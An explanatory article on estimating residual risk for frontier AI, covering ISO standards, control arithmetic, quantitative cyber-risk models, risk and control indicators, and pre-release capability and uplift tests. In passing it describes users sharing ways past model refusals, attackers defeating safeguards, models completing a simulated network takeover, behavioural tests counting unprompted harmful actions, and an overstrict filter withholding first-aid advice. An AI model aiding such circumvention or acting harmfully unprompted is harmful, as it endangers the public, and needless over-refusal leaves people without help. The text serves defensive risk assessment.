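# Residual risk analysis for AI systems: reassessing probability and severity after mitigation

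## What is residual risk, and why is it assessed again?

Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place. Safety engineers use the term for products such as machine tools and medical devices, and artificial intelligence developers now use it for their most capable models. A developer that fears criminal misuse of a model may train it to refuse certain requests, filter its answers and check who the customers are. Some misuse will still get past all of these controls. Residual risk analysis means estimating how likely the remaining harm is and how severe it would be, and correcting the estimate when new evidence arrives.

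A car's seat belt illustrates the vocabulary. *Harm* in this example is the injury. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, usually called Guide 51, defines harm more broadly as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *Severity* is how much harm results if the harmful event happens, from a bruise to a death. *Probability* is how likely that event is in a stated period, such as a year of driving. It depends on how much time the driver spends on the road, how often crashes occur, and the driver's chance of avoiding or limiting the injury.

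*Unmitigated risk*, which many writers call inherent risk, is the risk to the same driver with no belt in the car. A *control* is a measure that lowers probability or severity, and *mitigation* is the reduction of risk by applying controls. The belt makes injuries less severe but doesn't reduce the number of crashes. *Residual risk* is the risk of injury that remains with belts as people actually wear them. Some passengers leave them unbuckled, others wear them badly, and a few crashes are too violent for any belt. An estimate from crash tests in which every dummy wears its belt correctly would therefore be too low.

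ISO and IEC hold that all products carry some residual risk, and they define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the current edition of ISO 31000, is a guideline for organisations of any sort. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are those of the organisation applying the guideline and the effect may be good or bad. A software company that might miss a launch date faces a risk under this definition, and so does one that might sell twice as much as it planned. Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. This definition covers only harm, including harm to people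 who have no connection with the organisation.

Safety work uses the Guide 51 definition because a company can reduce the risk to its own objectives without reducing the risk of injury to the public. For example, a developer that insures itself against lawsuits reduces the uncertainty in its finances, but the people its product might injure face the same danger as before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of unsettled questions about the most capable AI systems, takes its sequence of stages from ISO 31000 but the content of those stages from Guide 51, because the main aim with such systems is to protect human life and physical integrity. It therefore does not count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation, because neither reduces the harm.

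Discrimination and human rights violations, which people also fear from AI, do not fit easily under the narrower definition's terms of injury and damage. Ziosi and colleagues observe that such harms are hard to estimate clearly even on rough qualitative scales. ISO 31000 also has a useful note to its definition of a control, in which ISO warns that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. Residual risk therefore has to reflect how the controls actually perform, including their failures.

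Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but the definition doesn't specify how to combine them. Multiplying probability by the amount of harm gives an expected loss, which is the same for a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as for one certain death. Many people would not treat the two alike, and the product alone doesn't show that difference. ISO/IEC therefore want a statement of tolerable risk to cover both probability and severity.

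### What ISO 14971 requires after each control

ISO 14971 is the risk-management standard for medical devices, including software. It is more concrete than Guide 51 about what happens once a control is in place. According to the current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), makers of other products could use the process too. Jos van Vroonhoven (2022), who works for the device maker Philips, explains the process step by step in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*. It starts with a plan in which the manufacturer writes down its criteria for acceptable risk before judging any particular risk. The standard sets no acceptable levels, so the manufacturer has to set and defend its own.

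The manufacturer then lists the situations in which the device could hurt someone and estimates the risk of each. It must include the milder outcomes, because a lesser injury that happens often can be a larger risk than the worst case. Where a risk is too high, the manufacturer looks for controls in a fixed order of preference: inherently safe design, then protective devices, then warnings and training. ISO/IEC use the same order because experience has shown that features built into a product are likely to keep working, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or a user can defeat it, and people do not always follow instructions.

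After adding a control, the manufacturer has to verify that it is in place and effective, then estimate the remaining risk again and compare it with the criteria in the plan. If the risk is still too high, the manufacturer looks for another control. If no further control is practicable, it may gather evidence on whether the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If they don't, it can redesign the device or narrow its intended use, for instance by excluding vulnerable patients. If that also fails, it has to abandon the device.

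The manufacturer must also check whether the control has introduced new risks or affected existing ones. For example, nurses may learn to ignore an alarm that warns them of a fault if it sounds ten times an hour. Similarly, an AI model's filter can be so strict that it withholds first-aid advice from someone who needs it.

After accepting each individual risk, the manufacturer judges the overall residual risk, which is all the remaining risks together. The overall risk can still be unacceptable. Several small risks may add up to a large one, and van Vroonhoven also gives the example of one control that is supposed to keep two independent risks low at the same time. The manufacturer weighs the overall risk against the benefits of the device's intended use, and the criteria for accepting it may differ from those for individual risks.

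The last part of the process begins when the device goes on sale. The manufacturer must actively collect information on its own device and on similar products rather than wait for complaints. It then asks whether anyone has found a hazard it missed, whether a risk it once accepted is still acceptable, whether the benefits have held up in practice, and whether safer technology has appeared. Depending on the answers, it may have to reassess an old risk, add a control or act on devices already in use. The British Standards Institution's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers to manufacturers' questions, recommends reviews at defined intervals to test the assumptions made before sale against data from after it. It also recommends having a way to call extra reviews when the rate of adverse events changes or a new risk emerges.

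A risk can also become unacceptable without increasing. ISO/IEC call for a review of the tolerable level of risk when advances in technology or knowledge make further improvement affordable. For example, a car with only lap belts is as dangerous as it was in 1965, but people would no longer accept it as a new design.

### Why subtraction misleads

A common formula defines residual risk as unmitigated risk minus the effect of controls. If "effect" means the total reduction from all the controls together, the formula is true by definition but doesn't help in finding the number. The formula becomes misleading when someone assigns each control a separate effect and subtracts them one after another, because controls usually act as successive filters, and each one acts only on what the previous one let through.

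Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 harmful requests reach an AI service in a month. A filter on incoming requests stops 90 percent of the harmful ones it meets, and a filter on outgoing answers stops 80 percent. Tested separately on the full thousand, they would stop 900 and 800, and subtraction would leave minus 700 harmful requests. What really happens is that the request filter lets 100 through and the answer filter stops 80 of those:

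1,000 × (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.80) = 20

How much of the reduction is due to each filter depends on their order. In the order given, the request filter stops 900 requests and the answer filter stops 80. If the answer filter came first, it would stop 800 and the request filter 180. When reassessing the risk, it is more useful to work out what happens if one filter breaks. Without the answer filter, 100 requests succeed each month, five times as many as with both filters working. Without the request filter, 200 succeed.

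Even the multiplication assumes that the answer filter works as well on requests that got past the first filter as it does on harmful requests in general. That is doubtful, because the requests that got past are probably better disguised. If the answer filter stops only half of them, 50 get through instead of 20.

Van Vroonhoven describes the same structure for medical devices, where a manufacturer may split the probability of harm, P, into two factors, so that P = P₁ × P₂. P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. In a car, good brakes lower P₁ and the seat belt lowers P₂. The same belt therefore prevents more injuries in a car with bad brakes, so no one can say how many injuries it prevents without knowing about the rest of the car.

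Sources disagree somewhat on whether to estimate the unmitigated risk at all. Van Vroonhoven discourages it where a control is a permanent part of the design, because the device without that control is purely theoretical. For AI, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI companies' safety policies with international standards, recommends evaluating risk both before and after mitigation, with an explicit procedure for what remains. The two positions are fairly close, because Van Vroonhoven's objection concerns permanent controls and many AI controls are less dependable. An insulating case stays on a medical device for its whole life, whereas a filter around an AI model is usually a separate piece of software that the developer can misconfigure or a clever user can defeat with the right wording. If a control can fail while the product keeps working,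 the product may well end up running without it, so an assessor needs some idea of how large the risk would then be.

### Residual risk and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to a world that already contains similar systems. Assessors can easily confuse it with residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation, because both are smaller than the unmitigated risk and both may appear in an argument for release. Suppose a new model, with its controls working as well as they do in practice, would play a part in 30 serious frauds a year. That is its residual risk. If the fraudster would have managed equally well with a rival's model in 25 of those cases, the marginal risk is 5 frauds a year.

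Marginal risk can change while the model and its controls stay the same. If a rival releases a laxer system, more of the 30 frauds would have happened anyway, so the marginal risk falls; it rises if the rival tightens its controls. A series of releases can also add up to a large increase in risk over the starting point, even if each adds little compared with the one before. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who use marginal risk state how they define it and which baseline they use. Without the baseline, a reader cannot tell whether "low marginal risk" describes a harmless model or a dangerous one whose competitors are also dangerous.

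### Why an estimate for an AI model goes out of date

A developer trains a language model to follow instructions and decline some requests, tests it, adds controls such as filters and account checks, and releases it to the public or to chosen customers. After release, the developer swaps in newer versions, connects the model to other software and adjusts the filters. Customers build it into their own services, and users share ways of getting past its refusals. Ziosi and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that the capabilities of such systems also depend on how people prompt them and which tools they connect. A risk estimate made at release is based on the model, controls and users at that time, so it may be out of date within months.

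A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises much current work on AI safety cases for focusing too heavily on the moment of release. The paper contrasts this with aerospace, where confidence in an aircraft comes from engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights that end without a crash are only part of the argument. It acknowledges that the AI work mentions monitoring after release, but argues that this work gives little attention to the rest of a system's life, from early design choices to retirement.

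Four kinds of evidence can change an AI assessment, and they bear on different parts of it:

- **Tests before release** show what the model can do and how it tends to behave. They mostly inform the unmitigated risk, and a better test may uncover an ability that an earlier one missed.
- **Measured performance of controls** covers matters such as the share of harmful requests that a filter stops and the share of the model's use to which the filter applies at all. A poor result raises the residual risk even if the model is no more capable than the developer thought.
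- **Monitoring after release** replaces guesses about how people will use the model with records of use, failures and harms.
- **New threat findings** concern the world outside the product. Investigators may learn that a criminal group has acquired the skills for an attack, or researchers may find a route from a model's answers to a harm that no one had considered.

Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and studies of how far AI helps people to cause harm into one coherent model of a risk. An absence of past incidents is especially easy to misread. ISO/IEC caution that it does not necessarily imply a low risk. For example, a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 90 percent chance of not happening at all in ten years.

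## How is an estimate of residual risk built?

To estimate residual risk, an assessor picks one way in which harm could happen and follows it from the model to the victim. The assessor estimates how likely each step is without AI, repeats the estimate with AI, and then works out how often the controls would interrupt the sequence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product of three terms:

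risk = how often someone starts the sequence × probability that the whole sequence succeeds × harm if it succeeds

The first two terms give the probability of harm, and the last gives its severity. For deliberate misuse, the team splits the first term into the number of people who try and the number of attempts each makes in a year. AI may affect these numbers differently, since it can draw more people into crime and let existing criminals work faster.

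### Choosing a scenario and a pathway

"Cyberattacks" is too broad a category to estimate, so Murray and colleagues narrow it by specifying who attacks, whom they attack and how. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, from which they pick a few, favouring attacks that have been common and in which AI seems likely to help. They acknowledge that this selection is biased towards familiar crimes. A wholly new attack, such as an AI agent spreading a worm among self-driving cars, would probably be left out. They consider this acceptable for a forecast of the next twelve months because they expect new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total in that time.

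The assessor then breaks the scenario into a risk pathway, the sequence of steps from the model's ability to the harm. The assessor works backwards from the harm and includes only the steps it requires, leaving out those that would merely help the attacker. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, and they show where a control would reduce the risk most. But too many steps can make the result worse. An expert who estimates whether a gang will get into a network can consider every kind of break-in, whereas a list of specific methods will miss some. Two experts may also imagine different methods at the same step, so their combined estimates may not match any real attack.

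In an invented example, 200 criminals a year seek an AI model's help with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each makes one attempt a year. To succeed, an attacker has to get into a company's network, reach its important systems, and lock the files before anyone intervenes.

### Estimating each step without AI and then with it

Suppose that without AI an attacker has a 0.50 chance of getting in. Attackers who get in have a 0.50 chance of reaching the important systems, and those who reach them have a 0.40 chance of locking the files. The chance of success is

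0.50 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.10

The second and third figures apply only to attackers who have completed the previous step. This matters because attackers who can get in are probably also better than average at the later steps.

Now suppose the model helps attackers fix faulty break-in code, which raises the first figure to 0.70 and leaves the others alone. The chance of success becomes 0.14. The uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of success that comes from using the model, is 0.04, although the model improved the first step by 0.20. With a mean loss of $2 million per successful attack, the unmitigated risk is

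200 × 0.04 = 8 extra successes a year

8 × $2 million = $16 million a year

The calculation leaves out losses from the 20 times a year the same criminals would have succeeded without AI. Murray and colleagues call the added risk "marginal risk". They measure it against a world in which criminals get no real help from AI, rather than one in which criminals could use a rival's model.

Finding real values is much harder. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a companion report that other papers cite as Barrett et al., applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of the nine involves gangs of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies through flaws in software exposed to the internet. The team had no direct count of such gangs. It started from an estimated 700 "affiliates", crews that use ransomware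 supplied by a larger operator, and made a chain of assumptions:

- About a third are gangs of the right size, which the team takes as 200.
- 40 percent of those attack companies of the right size, which leaves 80.
- 40 percent of those both steal and lock the data, which leaves 32.
- 29 percent of those get in through software flaws, which leaves about 10.

The team arrived at 1 gang with lower shares and 40 with higher shares, and used these as the ends of its range. Three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 attempted attacks per gang per year. The team settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

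The central values imply 2,000 attempted attacks a year. Multiplying the two low ends gives 75, and multiplying the two high ends gives 20,000. The two inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the range shows how uncertain the estimate is even before it accounts for AI.

The next task is to estimate what AI changes, for which there is little historical data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, an earlier study from 2025, argues that first estimates must therefore rely heavily on expert judgement, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for some risks of nuclear power plants. Murray and colleagues tie that judgement to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They ask, for example, how likely a crime group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if the hardest coding task its AI could reliably solve were task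 X. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, an assessor can use its benchmark score to find the corresponding estimate without consulting the experts again. This is convenient for reassessment, provided that the benchmark still distinguishes between models and the experts were right about what its tasks imply.

Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. Each expert can spend up to a month working part-time on a single risk model. To check the baseline figures, the team sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which it had secretly altered. The reviewer objected to all three, which suggests that this reviewer could spot wrong figures, but the team ran the test on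 only one person.

### Adding the controls

The $16 million in the invented example is the risk with no controls. Suppose the developer blocks harmful requests and monitors accounts for signs of crime. Ten percent of the attackers get past the blocking, and half of those escape detection until the model has given them what they need. Ten of the 200 attackers therefore get usable help. The other 190 still have their original 0.10 chance of success.

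200 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.4 extra successes a year

0.4 × $2 million = $0.8 million a year

An average of 0.4 successes doesn't mean that 0.4 of an attack happens every year. Most years have none and a few have two or more. Each attacker has a 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.002 chance of an extra success. If the attackers act independently, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

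If companies also add a different kind of control, keeping better backups and recovering sooner, the mean loss halves to $1 million. The expected loss falls to $0.4 million, but the chance of an attack remains 33 percent.

| Controls in place | Attackers with usable help | Extra successes a year | Chance of at least one | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 8 | over 99.9% | $16M |
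| Blocking | 20 | 0.8 | 55% | $1.6M |
| Blocking and detection | 10 | 0.4 | 33% | $0.8M |
| Blocking, detection and recovery | 10 | 0.4 | 33% | $0.4M |

Blocking and detection reduce probability, and recovery reduces severity. The developer could have reached the same $0.4 million by improving detection so that only a quarter of the remaining attackers escaped it. That would leave 0.2 extra successes a year and lower the chance of at least one to 18 percent. The expected loss alone doesn't show the difference between the two improvements. An insurer with thousands of clients might not care which one the developer chose, but a hospital that can't operate while its files are locked would prefer fewer attacks to less costly ones.

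The calculation assumes that the 50 percent was measured on attackers who had already got past the blocking, and that both controls cover every route to the model. It also assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently. If one attacker finds a trick that defeats both controls and sells it to the rest, successes will cluster. The long-run average could still be 0.4 a year, but more years would have no successful attack and some would have many.

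Murray and colleagues leave this stage out of their nine cyber models. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they have defeated its safeguards or because they run a modified copy of a model that anyone can download. The results are therefore estimates of unmitigated risk. Murray and colleagues say that an assessor could account for safeguards by multiplying these estimates by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access, which is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 in the invented example. They omitted this factor because determined attackers could still get round the safeguards of leading models at the time.

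### Combining uncertain estimates

So far each input has been a single number, but no one knows that there are exactly 200 attackers or that exactly 10 percent get past the blocking. Monte Carlo simulation carries the uncertainty in every input through to the result. The assessor describes each input as a range in which some values are more likely than others. A computer picks one value at random from each range, calculates the expected loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show which losses are typical and how widely they vary.

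Two picks from the invented example show why the spread can be so large. The computer might first pick 120 attackers, an uplift of 0.02, 5 percent getting past the blocking, 40 percent escaping detection and a mean loss of $1 million, which gives an expected loss of $48,000 a year. It might next pick 400 attackers, an uplift of 0.07, 20 percent getting past the blocking, 60 percent escaping detection and a mean loss of $4 million, which gives $13.4 million a year. No input differs by more than a factor of four, but the differences multiply, so the results differ by a factor of 280.

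Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's guesses and draw all the values for one run from the same expert. An expert who thinks criminals are highly capable may give high figures throughout, and mixing values from different experts within a run would lose that pattern. The model simplifies some other connections. For instance, it doesn't link the chance of success to the number of criminals, though a higher chance would probably attract more of them.

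The spread of results from such a simulation shows the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. Even if someone knew every input in the ransomware example exactly, there would still be a one in three chance of at least one extra attack next year. Estimating the chance of a bad year requires a further simulation of the attacks themselves.

Averages also hide rare, very large losses. Suppose that 99 percent of successful attacks cost $1 million each and 1 percent cost $101 million, perhaps because the victim supplies software to hundreds of other firms. The mean is still $2 million, and with blocking and detection the expected loss is still $0.8 million a year. But about half of that now comes from the $101 million attacks, which have roughly a 0.4 percent chance of occurring each year. Ten years of records would probably contain no such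 attack, in which case an analyst using them would estimate the mean loss at $1 million.

A control that works well in ordinary incidents may have no effect on the worst outcomes. If better backups halve the cost of ordinary attacks but not of the huge ones, the expected loss falls only to about $0.6 million, not $0.4 million.

Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates total risk where extreme outcomes matter, because they ask experts about the average outcome rather than the full range. They recommend modelling the extremes separately. In the cyber report, they add that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed a given amount over the expected loss.

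### What the nine cyber models found

The cyber report covers attacks ranging from simple invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It breaks them into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a popular catalogue of attackers' tactics. In the baseline for ransomware against smaller companies, a gang has a 60 percent chance of getting in, 50 percent of running its code, 70 percent of gaining higher privileges, 65 percent of moving through the network and 80 percent of doing the final damage. Multiplying these figures gives the whole attack about an 11 percent chance of success. Roughly 30 percent of the victims then pay.

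In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in the amateur fraud scenario, where AI can write convincing personal emails and gather information about targets. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI able to solve essentially all benchmark tasks. AI increased the risk mainly by bringing in more attackers in some scenarios, and by raising their chance of success or the damage they did in others.

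These findings depend heavily on who made the estimates. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached, nine accepted, and they estimated only the model of ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight models, the team instructed a language model to play five different security experts, and one human expert then checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened the gap, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high. Murray and colleagues conclude that the results from simulated experts may be systematically too low.

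The apparent exceptions are also doubtful. In the models of espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the AI of October 2025 reduced expected losses. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible, and small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large one. But the simulated experts also replaced lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more even ones. For example, if the best guess is 10 gangs and the range is 1 to 40, the average is above 10 because the range extends much further above the best guess than below it. Narrowing the range to between 5 and 15 lowers the average, even if the best guess stays the same and the estimator has learned nothing new about the gangs. This narrowing could explain at least part of the reported decrease.

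The human experts' estimates also had problems. Experts whose guesses are far from the group's should usually give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another, so some experts may have been consistently overconfident or underconfident. They also disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The resulting distribution of total risk was so lopsided that its average, which depended on a few very high estimates, was above the middle half of the values.

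The team does not recommend using its exact numbers for decisions, and considers the results more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. That seems right, but even comparisons between scenarios need care when simulated experts supplied most of the figures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop paper, still counts this work among a few publications that provide the field's methodological foundation.

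### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

A developer can't rerun a full set of expert interviews every time a model or a filter changes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes using two measurements instead. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a measurable proxy for the effectiveness of the controls, such as the share of harmful requests they stop. The developer sets a threshold for each, and if the model reaches the risk threshold, the controls must reach theirs.

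The link between the two is the *risk tolerance*, the level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. It is a form of acceptance criterion, a standard set in advance for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as a probability and a severity over a period of time. When severity is hard to quantify, they allow describing the harmful event in words and giving it a numerical probability, such as at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

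Once the developer has set two of the three quantities, the risk model determines the third. Suppose the tolerance in the ransomware example, before the recovery measure, is an expected loss of $1 million a year. With an uplift of 0.04, the unmitigated risk is $16 million, so the controls may let through at most 1/16 of the attackers, or 6.25 percent. They let through 5 percent, which is within the limit. If a new model has an uplift of 0.08, the limit falls to about 3.1 percent and the same controls are no longer sufficient. The developer can also calculate the highest acceptable uplift for a given set of controls, which is 0.05 for controls that let through 5 percent.

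Campos and colleagues expect developers to need that last version most often, because few controls exist for the most severe risks and capability is the main thing developers can vary. They argue that if the controls can't reach their threshold, development should stop until the controls can.

The paired thresholds are simple to apply, but they are reliable only if the risk model behind them is accurate. If there are actually 400 attackers rather than 200, the controls must let through no more than 3.1 percent, even though the AI has not changed. A developer who keeps checking the two indicators without revisiting the number of attackers would miss the problem.

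### Numbers or words?

Many assessments contain no such calculation. Instead, the assessor calls the risk "low" or "moderate", or places it in a *matrix*, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. This is quicker than calculating and can be sensible for sorting a long list of risks when there is hardly any data.

Matrices are much worse at showing how a risk has changed. In an invented matrix, "medium" probability means 10 to 50 percent a year and "medium" severity means a loss of $1 million to $10 million. The ransomware risk after blocking and detection, with a 33 percent chance and a $2 million mean loss, falls in the middle cell. Better detection would cut the chance to 18 percent, and better recovery would cut the loss to $1 million, but the risk would stay in the middle cell with either improvement or both.

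A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 12 percent chance of losing $1.5 million is medium on both scales, with an expected loss of $180,000. A 9 percent chance of losing $9 million gets a lower rating because its probability falls just under the cutoff for medium, but its expected loss is $810,000.

If likelihood bands each cover a wide numerical range, assessors do not have to claim more precision than they have, and readers can still find out what "unlikely" means. Murray and colleagues describe one such scheme, by Wisakanto and colleagues, which has ten risk levels and explicit odds for each likelihood band. As with any other matrix, small changes may not show up in it, since a control that halves a risk may leave it in the same band.

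The main objection to full quantification is that it suggests precision no one has. A manager may compare a figure of $0.8 million with a limit of $1 million and consider the matter settled, even though the inputs may be guesses by a handful of people. Long chains of steps make this worse. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, another 2025 paper, points out that high confidence in an overall claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim it depends on. If ten independent claims each have a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent.

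Murray and colleagues believe that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation still allow confident overall claims. This answers only part of the objection, because the simulation carries forward the uncertainty in the inputs but omits any pathway that no one thought of. The team set the allowance for unlisted pathways to zero to keep the model simple, so its ranges are likely to be too narrow even if every expert is well calibrated.

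Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a verbal rating depends on the same guesses but hides them. An assessor who calls the ransomware risk "moderate" must have some idea of how many attackers there are and how many of them the controls stop. If two assessors disagree about "moderate", they may have different attackers in mind or mean different things by the word, and neither can tell which. If one has written 200 attackers and the other 2,000, they know what to investigate. Murray and colleagues also argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the annual figures show no increase, someone has to review the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is compatible with almost any outcome.

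The reply is more convincing as a case for showing the calculation than for trusting the final figure. Writing down the number of attackers lets others criticise a weak assumption, which is useful even when the number is poor. It doesn't make the total reliable enough to compare with a limit, especially when human and simulated experts can differ by a factor of ten. An assessor can get most of the benefit by publishing each input with its range and the reason for that range, and by treating the result as unsettled whenever its range includes the limit.

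Observed events are more useful for correcting estimates of frequent risks than of rare ones. Ransomware attacks happen often enough for a large error to show up in yearly records, although Murray and colleagues warn that AI and criminal practice are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a trend to any one model. Yearly records can't be used in this way to check the estimate for a catastrophe that might happen once in a century.

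## What can tests before release say about probability and severity?

The ransomware example used an assumed increase in an attacker's chance of success, from 0.10 to 0.14. Before release, a developer has no customers to observe, so it has to base such figures largely on tests. A *capability test* measures whether the model can complete a task, such as breaking into a practice network. Failure suggests the model would be of little use to an attacker for that task. Success shows that the model could help, but not how much it would help a particular person, who may already have the skill or may be unable to act on the model's answers. An *uplift trial* measures that help by giving the model to one group but not another and comparing their results. Neither kind of test shows how many people will attempt an attack.

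*Behavioural tests* check for harmful actions that no user asked for. The tester gives the model a task, often one with an obstacle or a temptation, and counts how often it does something harmful. Because the model itself starts the sequence that leads to harm, the count is evidence about the first term of the risk formula, how often someone or something starts that sequence. Developers also rely on these tests when they argue that the risk from misaligned behaviour is low.

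Tests before release provide much less information about severity. A test on a practice network can show that a model can take over a whole company's systems rather than one computer, in which case the assessor can't assume that attacks will stay small. But it can't show how much a real company would lose, how soon its staff would notice or whether it would have good backups. To estimate these, the assessor still needs records of past incidents and expert judgement.

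### Which controls were running?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often switches off a model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests and answers. OpenAI says in an account of outside testing that AISI did this to measure underlying capability. The results help assess unmitigated risk, so the assessor still has to account for the controls. Testing the released system with all its controls running helps assess residual risk directly.

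Confusing the two leads to large errors. In the ransomware example, the controls cut the average uplift across all attackers from 0.04 to 0.002. A trial of the released product would directly measure an uplift of roughly 0.002. An assessor who then multiplied this by the 5 percent of attackers who get past the controls would count the controls twice and get a figure 20 times too low.

If testers examine only the released system and it gives no useful answer, they may not know whether the model lacked the ability or a filter stopped it. Tests with "controls off" need to define that term, because disabling a classifier doesn't remove the refusals that a model learned in training. Measuring the strength of the controls requires separate tests.

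### Capability tests that models outgrow

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network intended as its hardest hacking test. It did not deliberately plant any weaknesses in the network. A model started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI published these results in December 2026.

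A test is *saturated* when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, because a model with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The larger problem is that a model that could solve far harder tasks would get the same perfect score. Where experts tied their estimates to the hardest task a model could solve, as in the cyber models, a perfect score makes the estimate a minimum, and the assessor has to ask the experts about harder tasks.

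Time and cost can still be useful measurements after the success rate reaches its limit. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Cheaper attacks might increase the number of attempts, which is a separate part of the estimate from the chance that each attempt succeeds.

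The result is also a poor guide to how often an attack on a real company would succeed. According to Help Net Security, the task was easier because the network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections, and a mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Zero Energy may therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended company, even though it may also understate what the models can do.

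Testers can build harder tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that require a model to break into real software and hardware in which no flaws were planted. Astra did better than Sol, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top difficulty group. The challenges can therefore still be used to measure improvement.

A low score can also mislead if the tester hasn't drawn out all of the model's ability. Evaluators usually limit how much computing an AI agent can use on a task. When AISI raised those limits, the models' measured capability and the apparent speed of progress both changed. A failure under a low limit is therefore reasonable evidence of what the model could do for an amateur who would spend little on computing, but weaker evidence of what it could do for a state that could spend a thousand times as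 much.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

An uplift trial avoids some of these problems because it measures what people achieve with the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public trial of novices on laboratory skills with both peaceful and dangerous uses. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not language models, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running.

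For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together imitated *reverse genetics*, in which a scientist makes a virus from its known genetic sequence. The team gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group each participant belonged to.

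The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce that difference, but with only nine successes, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data were compatible with models making novices much less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

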